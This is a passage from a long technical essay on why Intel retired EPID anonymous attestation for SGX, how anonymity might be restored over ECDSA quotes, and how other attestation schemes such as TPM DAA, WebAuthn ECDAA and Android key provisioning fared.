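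Ernie Brickell, EPID's co-inventor, filed a patent application for Intel in March 2017, *Using a trusted execution environment as a trusted third party providing privacy* (Brickell, 2019). It proposes giving each platform an identifiable key and having an enclave on a server issue anonymous certificates to platforms that prove they hold one. If a verifier had convincing evidence that someone had stolen a platform's key, the enclave could reveal which certificates belonged to that platform so that a revocation authority could cancel them all. Brickell describes his policies as balancing verifiers' need to revoke compromised keys with users' need for privacy. However, he gives the threat from quantum computers as the reason for replacing EPID, and does not complain about the burden of its revocation lists.

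Intel's silence is only weak evidence against revocation as a cause. A company has little reason to advertise a weakness in a security scheme it still operates, and Intel had issued billions of EPID credentials for other devices.

### Three reasons to doubt it

The timing counts against the idea that stolen keys prompted the new option. The patent application *Flexible provisioning of attestation keys in secure enclaves* (Scarlata, McKeen and colleagues, 2018) describes a platform that can hold an EPID key and an ECDSA or RSA key side by side. Intel filed the first version on 3 June 2016, about two years before researchers extracted an SGX attestation key. Its engineers could have foreseen trouble with revocation, but they presented the design as a way for different applications and services to use different kinds of key.

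Intel also kept EPID on the Xeon E-2200 and E-2300 server series, which came out after DCAP and support both methods. If Intel had found EPID's revocation unmanageable, it would have had little reason to keep adding chips that depended on it.

EPID could also have handled a thief who used one stolen key openly, for example to sign false quotes for anyone who asked. Intel could have blocked the key by putting the signature from one of those quotes on the SigRL. That entry would have added at most 10 milliseconds to each attestation by an honest chip in the group. The method becomes impractical when Intel has to revoke hundreds or thousands of separate keys, but there is no public sign that it ever had to do so under EPID.

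### Whether TCB recovery did most of the work

TCB recovery replaces the keys of all patched machines, which left fewer cases for the revocation lists. Intel numbers the recoveries in its *Platform Security Guidance*, reaching 18 with the updates of September and November 2024, although many of the updates did not affect every processor. Intel at first wrote a separate attestation document for each SGX recovery, then in April 2021 switched to a table covering past and future ones. Recovery had become routine, but no public record shows that SGX's SigRL ever held a real entry.

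The difficulty Intel discussed openly was getting owners to install updates. In *Change to Planned Attestation Service (EPID) Enforcement Date for recent microcode/software updates*, a forum moderator, Sahira_Intel, announced that Intel would delay enforcing one of the 2022 updates through IAS. Intel's partners had asked for changes, and some affected products had faults that Intel still had to resolve. Intel hoped to begin enforcement by 18 April 2023. Until enforcement began, developers could not use IAS to require the update.

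ECDSA did not remove this problem, since owners still have to install updates. Local verification lets each verifier decide how long to wait, but Intel could have allowed the same under EPID. The one clear benefit for Intel was that patched platforms no longer had to join a new EPID group.

Recovery cannot always replace a revocation list. If a thief physically extracts a key from a fully patched machine, an update may not be able to shut the key out, and Intel has to revoke it individually. Revocation may therefore still have been a reason for leaving EPID out of multi-processor servers. But Intel said in 2025 that it had not designed those servers' memory encryption to withstand such attacks, so it may not have planned their attestation around them either.

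### SGX disappears from ordinary PCs

Intel introduced SGX with its 6th-generation Core processors in 2015, and its datasheet for the 12th generation lists SGX as deprecated, according to Hackaday's *SGX Deprecation Prevents PC Playback Of 4K Blu-ray Discs*. The 11th-generation datasheets do too, according to Inverse's *Intel is cutting Blu-Ray support from next-gen processors*. The 11th generation went on sale in 2020 and the 12th in late 2021. PCs with these processors could not play 4K Blu-ray discs, because the discs' copy protection required SGX. Brickell and Li had film protection in mind as one use for EPID.

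Maruccia (2023) reported in *After deprecation, Intel's SGX technology is still messing with users' security* that Intel had abandoned SGX on its latest PC processors but was still developing it for its Xeon server line. Intel says it has no plans to deprecate SGX on the Xeon Scalable processors that support it.

When Intel dropped SGX from new PC processors, most of the reason for EPID went away, since anonymity mattered far more for PCs than for servers. Intel described IAS as a service for "client-based (privacy focused) usages on PCs or workstations". The only new chips that could still use IAS were in the Xeon E line, and their owners could use ECDSA instead. The number of machines that needed IAS could then only fall as people replaced their old PCs.

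Intel has made no statement connecting the two decisions, so the link is an inference, but it fits the closure well. The removal of SGX from PCs may also help explain why Intel left EPID out of its new server chips. A user on Intel's forum had already noticed that the 11th-generation processors lacked SGX when the 3rd-generation Xeon Scalable processors were the latest to support it, so the two changes came close together. Because Intel was taking SGX out of PCs, it had less reason to extend a scheme for protecting PC users to new servers. The removal cannot explain why Intel introduced DCAP in 2018, when its new PC processors still had SGX.

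It is unclear why Intel dropped SGX from PCs. Hackaday points to the many vulnerabilities that researchers had found in it. These were slow to fix on PCs, and Maruccia notes that Intel was still patching SGX flaws in Core processors in February 2023. If Intel dropped SGX to avoid this patching work, then security problems contributed to EPID's end, but switching PCs to ECDSA would not have reduced the work much.

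### Intel's explanation in 2025

Intel said it closed IAS because many of the products that used the service had passed the end of their servicing lifetime, newer products supported only ECDSA, and it had "elected to focus future enabling support on more recent products". This explanation was unrelated to the merits of EPID.

In its advance announcement, Intel said that many of these products "have exceeded or are approaching" the end of servicing, so it did not wait for every EPID machine to reach that point. The later notice omits "are approaching" but still refers only to "many" products.

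Age is a credible reason for closing IAS. Intel had to maintain it for a shrinking set of machines, many of which no longer received security updates. Under ECDSA, a product that Intel no longer services cannot get a positive attestation result after the next TCB recovery. If Intel had applied the same rule to EPID, IAS would eventually have rejected most of the machines that still depended on it.

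The other half of Intel's explanation, that newer products supported only ECDSA, is partly circular, because Intel had decided not to give them EPID. It explains why the service had no future by 2025, but not why Intel made the earlier decision. Intel has since removed EPID attestation from version 2.28 of its SGX platform software for Linux.

### Servers with several processors

Intel dropped EPID from the 3rd-generation Xeon Scalable line, which also brought SGX to dual-socket processors. Intel had earlier told a forum user that no dual-socket processor on the market supported SGX. Xeon E processors, which run only in single-socket systems, kept EPID.

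SGX originally derived its keys from secrets inside a single processor. If an operating system moved an enclave to another processor, the enclave would have had different keys there and could not have read its own stored data. Johnson and colleagues solve this by having the processors generate random shared keys when the platform is assembled. Each processor encrypts its own copy, so the keys survive if another processor fails.

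The owner must then register the platform with Intel. Intel's registration service checks that each processor is genuine and in good standing, then issues certificates for the platform as a whole. An owner who adds a processor later must get the service's approval before the other processors share their keys with it.

Registration would have complicated EPID too, since a platform had to prove its identity to Intel before it could join a group, but it did not rule EPID out. Johnson and colleagues write that after registration, the existing infrastructure can recognise a multi-processor platform just as it does a standard client. In principle, a registered server could then have signed a request to join an EPID group. Their paper does not describe EPID as an obstacle and mentions it only in the list of references.

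The error Kris got on a rented server fits this reading. Ken, from Intel's support staff, suggested that EPID provisioning had probably failed because Intel's back-end server did not recognise the platform. This suggests that Intel's service lacked support for the platform, not necessarily that the chip was incapable of EPID. To add that support, Intel would have had to connect its EPID provisioning to the new registration system, then create and maintain groups for the new processors. Its data-centre customers had asked for something else, so it may have decided the work was not worthwhile.

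Johnson and colleagues say Intel's main aim was to leave SGX's programming interface unchanged, so that an application written for a PC would "just work" on a server. Because of the omission, applications that attested through EPID did not.

### Quantum computers

Someone with a powerful enough quantum computer could break EPID. They could recover a chip's secret f from a single signature, then find every other stored signature made with the same f. They could also recover Intel's issuing key γ from a group's public key and create as many false members as they liked.

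Brickell raises the threat of quantum computers in his patent, but he includes ECDSA among the algorithms they could break. An attacker with a quantum computer could work out a platform's private key from its public key and sign false quotes. ECDSA quotes have no anonymity to lose, but they would be no better protected against forgery than EPID quotes. Fear of quantum computers therefore cannot explain why Intel chose ECDSA over EPID.

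The threat from quantum computers could have discouraged Intel from investing in EPID for the long term. Brickell wrote that researchers had not yet found a quantum-resistant replacement for EPID, and the designs that Jeudy and Sanders describe in 2026 still produce very large signatures when the SigRL is long. An ordinary signature scheme is easier to replace because the certificates and CRLs can keep working much as before. But Intel has not given this as a reason for the change, and Brickell responded to the threat by looking for another way to keep attestation anonymous.

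### The causes compared

The direct evidence in the table is what Intel has stated or documented. The indirect evidence and the final column are inference.

| Cause | Direct evidence | Indirect evidence | What it explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers' demand for control and local verification | Intel has given this reason since 2018 | Researchers measured long delays with IAS; many data centres keep servers offline | The new option, well; EPID's absence from new server chips, only in part, because the two methods could coexist; the closure, only in part |
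| Difficulty of revocation | None; Intel has not named it as a reason | For: costs grew with the SigRL, and the new servers were more exposed to physical theft of keys. Against: Intel designed the alternative by 2016, kept EPID on Xeon E and relied on TCB recovery | Possibly a contributing cause of EPID's absence from new server chips; little sign that it caused the new option or the closure |
| Removal of SGX from ordinary PCs | Datasheets list SGX as deprecated from the 11th generation; Intel does not link this to EPID | IAS served mainly PCs and workstations, where anonymity mattered most | The closure, well; possibly EPID's absence from new server chips; not the new option |
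| Ageing products and a focus on newer ones | Intel's closure notices | IAS had fewer and fewer machines to serve | The closure only |
| Registration of multi-processor servers | Intel documents the new procedure but does not link it to EPID | EPID disappeared from the line that needed registration and stayed on Xeon E; supporting it would have meant extra work | Possibly EPID's absence from new server chips; neither of the other two events |
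| Threat from quantum computers | Brickell's patent, which says that ECDSA is vulnerable too | Ordinary signatures are easier to replace than EPID | None of the three; at most, a reason not to invest further in EPID |

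## What did users lose, and can anonymity be restored?

Services that ran SGX on their own servers mostly lost time and some old machines when IAS closed. Owners of hardware that could not produce ECDSA quotes lost remote attestation, and everyone who moved to ECDSA lost their platforms' anonymity. Other parties can restore that anonymity without Intel's help, but every method either makes revocation harder or requires trusting another party.

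### Four migrations

Signal's users lost no anonymity when the messaging app moved to DCAP, because the quotes came from its servers and not from their phones. Signal uses enclaves on those servers to store secrets that users can recover with a PIN. The enclave limits guesses, because an attacker could otherwise try every PIN. Signal built a second version of this service partly to move to DCAP, but also to let it recover from crashes automatically and use newer processors, whose enclaves can hold hundreds of gigabytes. The new version had to allow for those processors' weaker memory protection. Signal archived the code of the first version, *Secure Value Recovery Service (Beta)*, on 14 October 2023, more than 17 months before IAS closed.

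Secret Network is a blockchain whose independent operators process confidential data in enclaves. It planned to switch to DCAP on 21 May, evidently in 2024, since it expected Intel to drop EPID "next year". The new software still accepted EPID until Intel phased it out, so operators had more than ten months to move. After moving, they could use 3rd- to 5th-generation Xeon Scalable processors, which Secret Network expected to improve performance and make the network cheaper to run overall. A participant in the project's GitHub discussion *[Feature] New Enclave Attestation Method with ECDSA* expected a wider choice of hardware but no savings on it.

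Oasis, another blockchain network, told operators in *Set up Trusted Execution Environment (TEE)* that all nodes using EPID had to move to DCAP, and that anyone whose machines did not support DCAP needed newer hardware. Other operators had to remove the EPID packages, configure a source for Intel's certificates, test the result and restart the node. Some cloud providers required them to use the provider's own caching service, and servers with several processors also had to be registered with Intel. On 8 January 2025, Oasis announced in *Mainnet IAS Proxy Node (deprecated) is begin decommissioned* that it would switch off the relay between its network and IAS. It did so on 28 January, about nine weeks before IAS closed and months after DCAP had replaced the relay.

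Phala, which rewarded people for running SGX machines on its network, had added DCAP support in a software update. According to Phala's *Proposal* from September 2025, about 29,000 of these machines were still active nearly six months after IAS closed. Phala proposed to wind down the network in November because its contract for a place on a larger blockchain was expiring and Intel was concentrating on TDX. On 30 September, Phala (2025) announced that it was shutting down all its SGX machines in response to the WireTap attack. Phala did not cite EPID as a reason for either decision.

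None of the four projects reported an outage when IAS closed. Signal, Secret Network and Oasis had prepared months in advance, so their experience is little guide to how developers who missed Intel's warnings fared.

Secret Network later moved to exclude some machines that still worked after the switch to ECDSA. *Upcoming Network Upgrades* scheduled a ban for early December 2025 on Xeon E-2200, E-2100 and older processors, which it described as end-of-life. The E-2200 series supports ECDSA attestation, so the closure of IAS alone would not have excluded it.

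Developers also have to change old programs. Intel removed several EPID functions from its SGX development kit, including the one that programs called to request a quote, and kept a more general function that handles ECDSA. A stored EPID quote that nobody sent to IAS before the service closed is now useless as evidence, because only Intel could decrypt its signature. Anyone can still check a report that IAS signed earlier.

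### How certificates link two workloads

Suppose the insurance firm's program runs on one of a hosting company's 40 SGX servers and sends a quote to every client that connects. A spy connects as a client and notes the PPID in the PCK certificate. He then rents capacity from the same company, starts several programs and looks up the PPID of each machine they run on. If one matches, he knows that his program is on the same machine as the firm's and can try to spy on the firm's program through the parts of the processor they share. Chen and colleagues warned in 2019 that public cloud customers could use PCK certificates for such co-location attacks.

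The spy does not need special access. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) notes that every virtual machine protected by TDX can obtain its host's PPID. If the hosting company places programs at random, the spy has a 64% chance of at least one match in 40 attempts and a 92% chance in 100.

With EPID, he would have needed another way to tell that his program and the firm's were on the same machine, such as measuring how much his slowed down when the firm's was busy. Even linkable quotes would not have helped, because his service ID and the firm's would have produced different pseudonyms for the same machine.

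Certificates also reveal information to people who aren't planning an attack. A client who collects a company's quotes for a month can count the servers that produced them. Someone who uses one home computer for two blockchain networks, under a different name on each, would show both the same PPID.

### Users who want to know where a machine is

A cloud server's identity is often not secret. Google runs a public registry in which anyone can look up a PPID to find out whether the machine belongs to Google. Flashbots, a company that runs services in TDX virtual machines, has added this check to its verification software so that users can tell whether a quote comes from a Google data centre or "potentially someone's basement". The lookup itself reduces privacy, because Google can see that somebody is checking a particular machine, much as Intel could see which enclaves developers were attesting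 through IAS.

Users want this information because an attacker with physical access to a machine can extract its attestation keys, and a quote does not show who has that access. Rezabek and colleagues give the example of a genomics firm that processes customers' data on a reputable cloud. The firm knows where its programs run, but its customers cannot confirm this from a quote.

Rezabek and colleagues propose a remedy called Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA), which combines the processor's quote with a second signed statement from a Trusted Platform Module that the cloud provider has certified. Both statements contain measurements of the same startup software. The protected virtual machine also includes a hash of the module's signing key in its quote, so an operator cannot pair a quote from a computer at home with a module in a data centre. They built a version for TDX servers on Google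 Cloud.

*Mind the Gap* (Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach, 2026) compares DCEA with Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements. In Intel's method, each machine generates an identity when the provider installs it, and the provider signs a statement that this identity belongs to its inventory. The hardware includes the identity in every quote, and the verifier looks for a matching statement. The owner can replace the identity by resetting the machine to its factory state, but until then it links the machine's quotes just as a PPID does. Unlike Intel's method, DCEA also checks the hypervisor, but it takes more work to integrate.

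Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach point out that both methods rely on the provider's records. If a dishonest employee takes a listed server home, it can keep passing the check until the provider's statement expires or the provider updates its inventory.

Several blockchain projects have formed the Proof of Cloud Alliance to share such records. zkVerify (2025), a member, describes a public registry that links hardware identities to verified physical locations. iExec's *Proof of Cloud* lists Secret Network, Phala and Oasis among the other members. All three networks once supported EPID, which hid the hardware identities that the registry records.

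After WireTap's researchers attacked its test network, Secret Network stopped admitting new machines and drew up a list of known and trusted ones. It later began accepting machines validated through Proof of Cloud, according to its *Mainnet Upgrade to 1.25*. Phala gives each of its cloud servers a unique hardware ID so that it can exclude any server that has been compromised or moved.

These are strong reasons to want more than an anonymous quote, but they don't require every verifier to see a permanent identifier. To keep out a computer in a basement, the verifier only needs to know that the machine is on the provider's list. A group signature can prove this without revealing which machine it is.

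### Adding anonymity on top of ECDSA

Intel identified each chip by its PPID before giving it an EPID key. Someone else could issue anonymous keys in the same way today, using the platform's ECDSA quote to identify it. The table compares two methods of this kind with two other ways of hiding the platform's identity. In all four, Intel or another chip maker still knows which hardware it certified.

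| Method | Who else learns the platform's identity | How to exclude a bad platform | What users have to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPERA: an enclave issues EPID keys | The issuing enclave, which does not keep it | Refuse it a key for the next group, or use EPID's revocation lists | The issuing enclave's code and hardware, and whoever has physical access to it |
| Brickell's anonymising service | The service's enclave, which can reveal it under fixed rules | Trace and revoke all its anonymous certificates | The same, plus enough honest auditors |
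| One key for a provider's whole fleet | The provider | The provider removes the machine; if the key has leaked, it replaces the key everywhere | The provider and every machine that holds the key |
| Zero-knowledge proof of an ECDSA quote | Whoever produces the proof | Intel adds its certificate to the CRL | The proof system and the software that implements it |

### An enclave that issues EPID keys

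In OPERA, Chen and colleagues' prototype, an issuing enclave runs an EPID group, and an attestation enclave on each platform signs quotes for the other enclaves there. The prototype relied on IAS, but they also outlined a version that uses DCAP instead:

1. The attestation enclave sends the issuing enclave an ECDSA quote and the platform's PCK certificate.
2. The issuing enclave checks them and gives the attestation enclave an EPID key, without storing the certificate or passing it on.
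3. The user checks quotes signed with this key against the group's public key. The issuing server's own PCK certificate comes with that key, so the user can also check the issuer.

Only the issuing server has to identify itself to users. The platforms would need to encrypt their certificates for the issuing enclave, or the server's operator could read them before they reached it.

Excluding a stolen key is harder. In the IAS version, each attestation enclave periodically proves that its platform is still in good standing and includes the date of the last check in the quotes it signs. It gives only the day because a more exact time could help a developer recognise the platform. This works for an honest platform, but a thief with a stolen PCK could sign a quote for an attestation enclave that does not exist. The issuing enclave would send him an EPID key, which he could use to sign quotes with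 any date he liked. If Intel later revoked the PCK certificate, the issuing enclave could not identify the EPID key to revoke, because it had kept no record.

One solution would be to start a new group every day and check each platform against the latest CRL before it joined. The thief's EPID key would then stop working within a day of the revocation. This should be practical, since setting up a platform in the prototype took about 0.4 seconds. Daily groups would also change every platform's pseudonym each day, so a service could no longer recognise a returning machine from one day to the next.

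A thief who extracted the issuing server's keys could do much more damage, because he could admit as many false members as he wanted. *Attestable Audit* (2026), which uses enclaves to certify properties of proprietary software, recommends that a neutral third party host the certifying service, because anyone with physical access and a reason to cheat could forge its certificates. For the same reason, a hosting company should not run the issuing server for its own machines.

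### Anonymous certificates with rules for linking them

In 2017, EPID's co-inventor Brickell proposed an anonymising service that would also run in an enclave but could trace a platform under certain conditions. The platform creates a new key pair, signs the public key with its identifiable key and tells the service which verifier the certificate is for. The service checks the signature, looks up that verifier's policy on linking and issues a certificate that states the policy but does not name the platform. The user can read the policy before deciding whether to use the certificate.

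One policy works much like an EPID basename. The service combines the verifier's name, the platform's certificate and a secret number into an identifier, which that verifier uses as a pseudonym for the platform.

Another policy allows the service to trace a certificate back to the platform. The certificate contains the platform's identity and the user's email address, encrypted with a key that only the service holds. If a key is stolen, the service can decrypt the identity and find all the platform's other certificates so they can be revoked. EPID had no equivalent, because nobody could identify which platform had made a signature.

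Brickell adds auditors to prevent secret tracing. With five auditors, for example, the service might need acknowledgements from three before it can link a certificate to a platform. The auditors then inform the user, so a corrupt administrator can't hide the tracing by blocking the service's emails. The administrator also can't install a version of the program with looser rules and use it to trace old certificates, because the hardware ties the stored secrets to the original code. For the same reason, a version with a security fix couldn't read the old secrets.

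All of this depends on the enclave's secrets staying protected. Someone who extracted the service's encryption key could identify the platform behind every certificate they had collected, without notifying any auditor. An attacker who broke into OPERA's issuing enclave could add false members but could not identify the platforms behind past quotes, because EPID keeps them anonymous even to the issuer. OPERA therefore protects privacy better if the hardware is compromised, though Brickell's design makes revocation easier.

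### One key for a whole fleet

A cloud provider can also hide which of its machines signed a report by having them all sign with the same key. AMD offers such a key, the Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK), for its protected virtual machines. AMD derives it from a secret assigned to the provider instead of one unique to the chip. The report must also leave out the chip's identifier, which would otherwise reveal the machine.

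Chen and colleagues describe a related idea for SGX from the research system VC3. An extra quoting enclave adds the cloud provider's signature to show that a genuine SGX machine also belongs to that provider. VC3 uses this signature alongside Intel's attestation, so the signature alone does not hide the platform. Chen and colleagues suggest combining it with OPERA, which would show that a quote came from one of the provider's machines without revealing which one.

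A provider-wide key gives the insurance firm much of what Proof of Cloud offers and stops the spy in the earlier example from matching certificates. But if the key leaks from one server, a thief can sign as any server in the fleet. Nobody can tell from the false quotes which server leaked the key, and the provider has to replace it on every machine. This is like revoking a whole EPID group, except that EPID could also exclude one chip at a time. The method suits a large provider with good physical security, but it doesn't help someone who owns a single machine.

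### Proving that a quote is valid without showing it

With a zero-knowledge proof, the platform could keep its ECDSA quote to itself and prove only that the quote would pass verification. The verifier would see the enclave's measurement and the data attached to the quote, but not the PCK certificate, the attestation key or the identifier in the quote's header. The proof would have to show that:

- Intel's intermediate authority signed the PCK certificate;
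- the PCK signed the quoting enclave's report, which contains a hash of the attestation key;
- the attestation key signed the application enclave's report;
- the certificate is not on the current CRL;
- the platform and its quoting enclave meet the required security level.

The proof therefore has to cover at least three ECDSA signatures. The verifier can check Intel's signatures on the CRL and the TCB information as usual, because these files are the same for every platform. Proving that a hidden signature is valid takes far more computation than checking a visible one, and the platform has to repeat the work for each quote. A platform could hand the work to a faster machine, but that machine's operator would see the certificate.

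Checking for revocation would take much less computation than it did under EPID, where a chip had to produce a separate proof for every entry on the SigRL. The platform and the verifier can each sort the serial numbers on the CRL and combine them into a hash tree. The platform then proves that its own number falls between two neighbouring entries and is therefore not on the list. This takes about 20 hashes for a list of 1,000 certificates and about 34 for 100,000.

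Intel still has to find out which certificate to revoke, but if a thief used a stolen key to produce these proofs, a suspicious verifier would have no PPID to report. The proof could include a pseudonym, such as a hash of the PPID and the verifier's name, so that the verifier could block the same platform next time. But anyone with a list of PPIDs could hash each one with that name and look for a match. Intel has such a list for every platform it has certified, and a cloud provider has one for its own machines, so this kind of pseudonym would hide the platform from others but not from them.

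## Have other anonymous attestation schemes lasted?

Intel's withdrawal of EPID was one company's decision, based in good part on its own product plans. Computers with a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), security keys for logging in to websites, and Android phones have also used methods to prove they are genuine without identifying themselves. EPID itself was used outside SGX. The schemes that relied on special signatures either found few users or depended on Intel. Google's current scheme for Android, which uses ordinary certificates and an intermediary, is still running.

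### Direct Anonymous Attestation in the TPM

Each TPM has a permanent endorsement key, which would identify the computer to every service that received it. To avoid this, the chip can show that key only to an intermediary, originally called a Privacy-CA, which certifies a fresh key for the chip to use elsewhere. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets login standards, gives two objections to this arrangement in its draft *FIDO ECDAA Algorithm v2.1* (2021). The intermediary must handle a heavy load and always be available, because devices need a new certificate for each login key. It also learns which services each user deals with, which makes it an attractive target.

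With Direct Anonymous Attestation (DAA), from which EPID descends, a chip contacts an issuer once to get a credential, then uses it to sign anonymously for any number of services without going through an intermediary each time. If a million laptops each registered with 20 websites, a Privacy-CA would have to answer 20 million requests, while a DAA issuer would answer only one million. Any service with the issuer's public key can check the signatures and reject those made with a publicly leaked private key. It can't reject signatures made with a stolen key that the thief keeps secret, a weakness that EPID later addressed.

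DAA entered the TPM specification with version 1.2, and version 2.0 chips also have commands that support it. But somebody still had to issue credentials and run services that accepted them, and Intel said it saw few services for TPM attestation when it designed SGX. This is weak evidence about DAA in particular, because Intel was describing every kind of TPM attestation and explaining why it had built its own service.

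### ECDAA and web logins

WebAuthn, a web standard from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), lets people log in to a website with a security key, phone or laptop, which the standard calls an authenticator. During registration, the authenticator can attest to its model, so that a bank, for example, could accept only models it considers secure. The authenticator creates a separate login key for each website so that websites can't use the keys to track its owner. An attestation that identified the device would let websites track the owner despite the separate keys.

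The early version of WebAuthn offered ECDAA, an elliptic-curve form of DAA, as one way to avoid this. An authenticator joined the group for its model once, in the factory or remotely, and disguised its credential differently for each registration. The website checked the signature, which was 356 bytes long with the smaller curves, and tested it against a "RogueList" of leaked private keys, much as a verifier used EPID's PrivRL. ECDAA had no equivalent of the SigRL, so honest devices did no extra work for revocation, but a website could not exclude a device whose stolen key nobody had found.

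In April 2020, *Remove ECDAA?* (de Water, 2020) proposed dropping ECDAA. De Water had found no support for it in the source code of Chromium or Firefox, and no authenticator in FIDO's public metadata that used it. He also pointed out that the specification was older than the security concerns Paragon Initiative Enterprises (2018) had published, so nobody seemed to have addressed them. Jones (2020) added the next day that the working group had already decided not to register an algorithm identifier for ECDAA, which made it "already unusable". *Remove mentions of ECDAA* (Langley, 2020) took it out of the draft on 27 May. According to PPC Land's *WebAuthn Level 3 lets one passkey cover at least five related domains*, the next edition of the standard came out in April 2021.

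Neither de Water nor Jones objected to anonymity or complained about the burden of revocation. The security concerns mattered, but the FIDO Alliance was still revising the algorithm a year after the W3C group had dropped it. Its 2021 draft corrects earlier weaknesses, though it could not correct weaknesses in the TPM 2.0 chips themselves. The draft also warns against one of the supported curves, which offers only about 96 bits of security, but other curves were available.

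Websites also had simpler choices. They receive no attestation unless they ask for it, and a website that accepts any model of authenticator has no reason to ask. When a website does ask, authenticators of the same model often share one attestation key, which hides the individual device without unusual cryptography. In the same month as de Water's proposal, the working group merged an "enterprise" attestation type for organisations that want to recognise individual devices, according to the W3C (2020) mailing list. Intel described a similar need in data centres.

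### One key for 100,000 phones

Android first used shared keys too. According to *Trust but verify attestation with revocation* (Barnes and Willden, 2019), makers of phones with Android 8.0 or later had to install a batch attestation key supplied by Google. The phone signed with this key, and the app's developer checked the signature and its certificates. Daniel Micay, a developer of the privacy-focused Android variant GrapheneOS, says each phone shared its key with at least 100,000 others. An app could therefore tell only that a phone belonged to a large batch.

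Suppose all 100,000 phones in a batch share one attestation key, and an attacker extracts it from one of them. Until Google revokes the key, the attacker can make any number of imitation phones that no service can tell from real ones. Revoking it also takes attestation away from the other 99,999 owners. Google cannot exclude only the compromised phone, because nothing in the signatures distinguishes one phone in the batch from another.

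Smaller batches reduce the number of phones excluded when a key leaks, but they also make each phone less anonymous. Suppose ten million phones were divided into batches of 100,000, and attackers extracted keys from ten phones in different batches. Google would have to either accept attestations forged with those keys or exclude a million phones. With batches of 1,000, it would have to exclude only 10,000, but each phone would be anonymous among only 999 others. Under EPID, revoking the ten leaked keys would take ten entries on PrivRL and wouldn't exclude any other phones.

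Barnes and Willden list accidental disclosure, mishandling and suspected extraction as reasons to revoke a batch key. Keys could leak without an attack on a phone, since manufacturers handled the private keys in their factories. According to XDA Developers' *Google’s Remote Key Provisioning will be mandated in Android 13*, owners could not fix a phone with a revoked key themselves and needed the manufacturer to repair it. The W3C similarly warns that if an authenticator's manufacturer cannot install new keys, websites may be unable to trust any further attestations from the affected devices.

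### Short-lived certificates for Android

Google's replacement, Remote Key Provisioning, gives each phone its own permanent key but does not show it to apps. Bires (2022), in *Upgrading Android Attestation*, describes how it works:

1. The phone generates a permanent key pair. The manufacturer sends Google the public half, and the private half stays in the phone's secure hardware.
2. Once the phone is online, it generates several attestation keys and signs a request for certificates with its permanent key.
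3. Google checks the request and certifies the attestation keys. The server that verifies the phone's permanent key does not see the attestation keys.
4. The phone stores the certificates and assigns a different key to each app that requests attestation. It gets new ones when they expire, generally within two months, or when it runs out.

This is close to the old Privacy-CA idea, but it avoids both of the FIDO Alliance's objections. The phone collects certificates in advance, so it does not have to contact Google's servers each time an app requests an attestation, and Google does not need to know which app will receive which certificate. The final signatures use ECDSA, as Intel's do in DCAP, but Google's certificates lack the permanent identifier that Intel's contain. The choice of ECDSA therefore did not in itself require Intel to give up anonymity.

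The phone's anonymity now depends partly on Google. Bires says the division between servers prevents Google from connecting an attestation key to the phone that requested it. But Google runs both servers, so users have to trust it to keep them separate, whereas EPID's mathematics was meant to make such trust unnecessary.

Separate keys for each app also have a drawback, because an app can recognise a phone by its key until the key changes. In *attestation key provisioning server choice precisions for the noob that i am*, a GrapheneOS user asked whether a key unique to one app on one phone was less private than a key shared by 100,000 phones. It is less private within a single app but more private across apps, because two apps that compare records see unrelated keys. Under the old scheme, they could narrow a phone down to its batch.

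Google mainly wanted phones to be able to recover from a compromise. It can refuse certificates to phones whose software it knows is compromised, then resume issuing them after an update, much as Intel does in a TCB recovery. If one phone's attestation key leaks, Google can revoke its certificate without affecting other phones, and the phone can obtain a new one. Even if nobody notices the leak, the certificate expires within about two months, compared with about seven years for Intel's PCK certificates.

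A stolen permanent key is harder to deal with, because the thief could keep requesting new certificates. Google could refuse those requests if it knew which phone the key came from, but the separation between its servers should prevent it from learning this from a suspicious attestation alone. Bires does not discuss this case. Google's scheme doesn't solve EPID's problem of identifying an unknown thief, though it makes most other kinds of revocation much easier.

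Google made the new scheme optional in Android 12 and compulsory in Android 13, and has maintained it since. The Android Open Source Project's *Remote Key Provisioning* describes an updatable component added in Android 14. According to Bayton's *What is the key attestation root certificate change in 2026?*, Google moved all phones with remote provisioning to a new root certificate from 10 April 2026.

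### EPID in chipsets and connected devices

Intel began putting EPID keys into its chipsets in 2008, with the 5 series, and said in 2016 that it had distributed more than 4.5 billion keys. It fuses each key into the chipset's Management Engine. The privacy goal was the same as for SGX.

Film services could use these keys, through a system called Intel Insider, to check that a player was genuine before sending it protected video. Intel also used them for one-time passwords. The three revocation lists were the same as in SGX, but service providers could check signatures themselves instead of sending them to Intel. Intel's key generation subsidiary was the only issuer.

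The 4.5 billion keys are a count of devices that could use EPID, whether or not they did. Most owners would never have known that their computer had one. Intel's notices about closing IAS concern SGX, so they do not show whether new chipsets still contain EPID keys or how many services still check signatures made with them.

EPID's other use was in onboarding, when a new connected device, such as a factory sensor, proves it is genuine and receives its settings from its owner's management system. Intel's Secure Device Onboard accepted either EPID or ECDSA as the hardware's proof of origin. According to Templeton, Intel contributed the software to LF Edge, a Linux Foundation project, in February 2020, and the FIDO Alliance then adopted the technology as the basis for its own standard.

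That standard also offered both methods. FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Device Onboard v1.0* (2021) has a section on each. The latest firm evidence of EPID's place in the standard is the security reference from FIDO Alliance (2022), which still lists EPID and ECDSA as the two supported kinds of attestation. The device attestation part of FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Device Onboard PS v2.0* (2026) has a section on post-quantum cryptography, which EPID's elliptic-curve signatures cannot provide. Inclusion in a standard is weak evidence of use, as ECDAA showed, and a manufacturer could choose ECDSA from the start to avoid relying on Intel's key facility.

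### What distinguishes the schemes that lasted

The table compares these schemes with EPID in SGX.

| Scheme | What hides the device | How to exclude one bad device | Who checks | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAA in the TPM | Anonymous signature | List its leaked key, or make signatures linkable | Any service with the issuer's public key | In the specification; Intel saw few services for TPM attestation of any kind |
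| ECDAA in WebAuthn | Anonymous signature | List its leaked key | The website | Removed in 2020 after no browser or device support could be found |
| Android batch keys | A key shared by a large batch | Impossible without excluding the batch | The app's developer | Replaced by remote provisioning |
| Android remote provisioning | Google's servers and short-lived certificates | Revoke its certificate, or refuse it new ones | The app's developer | Compulsory since Android 13; maintained in 2026 |
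| EPID outside SGX | Anonymous signature | Use PrivRL or SigRL | The service provider or Intel | Billions of keys by 2016; in the onboarding standard in 2022; later use uncertain |
| EPID in SGX | Anonymous signature | Use PrivRL or SigRL | Intel | Intel closed the service in 2025 |

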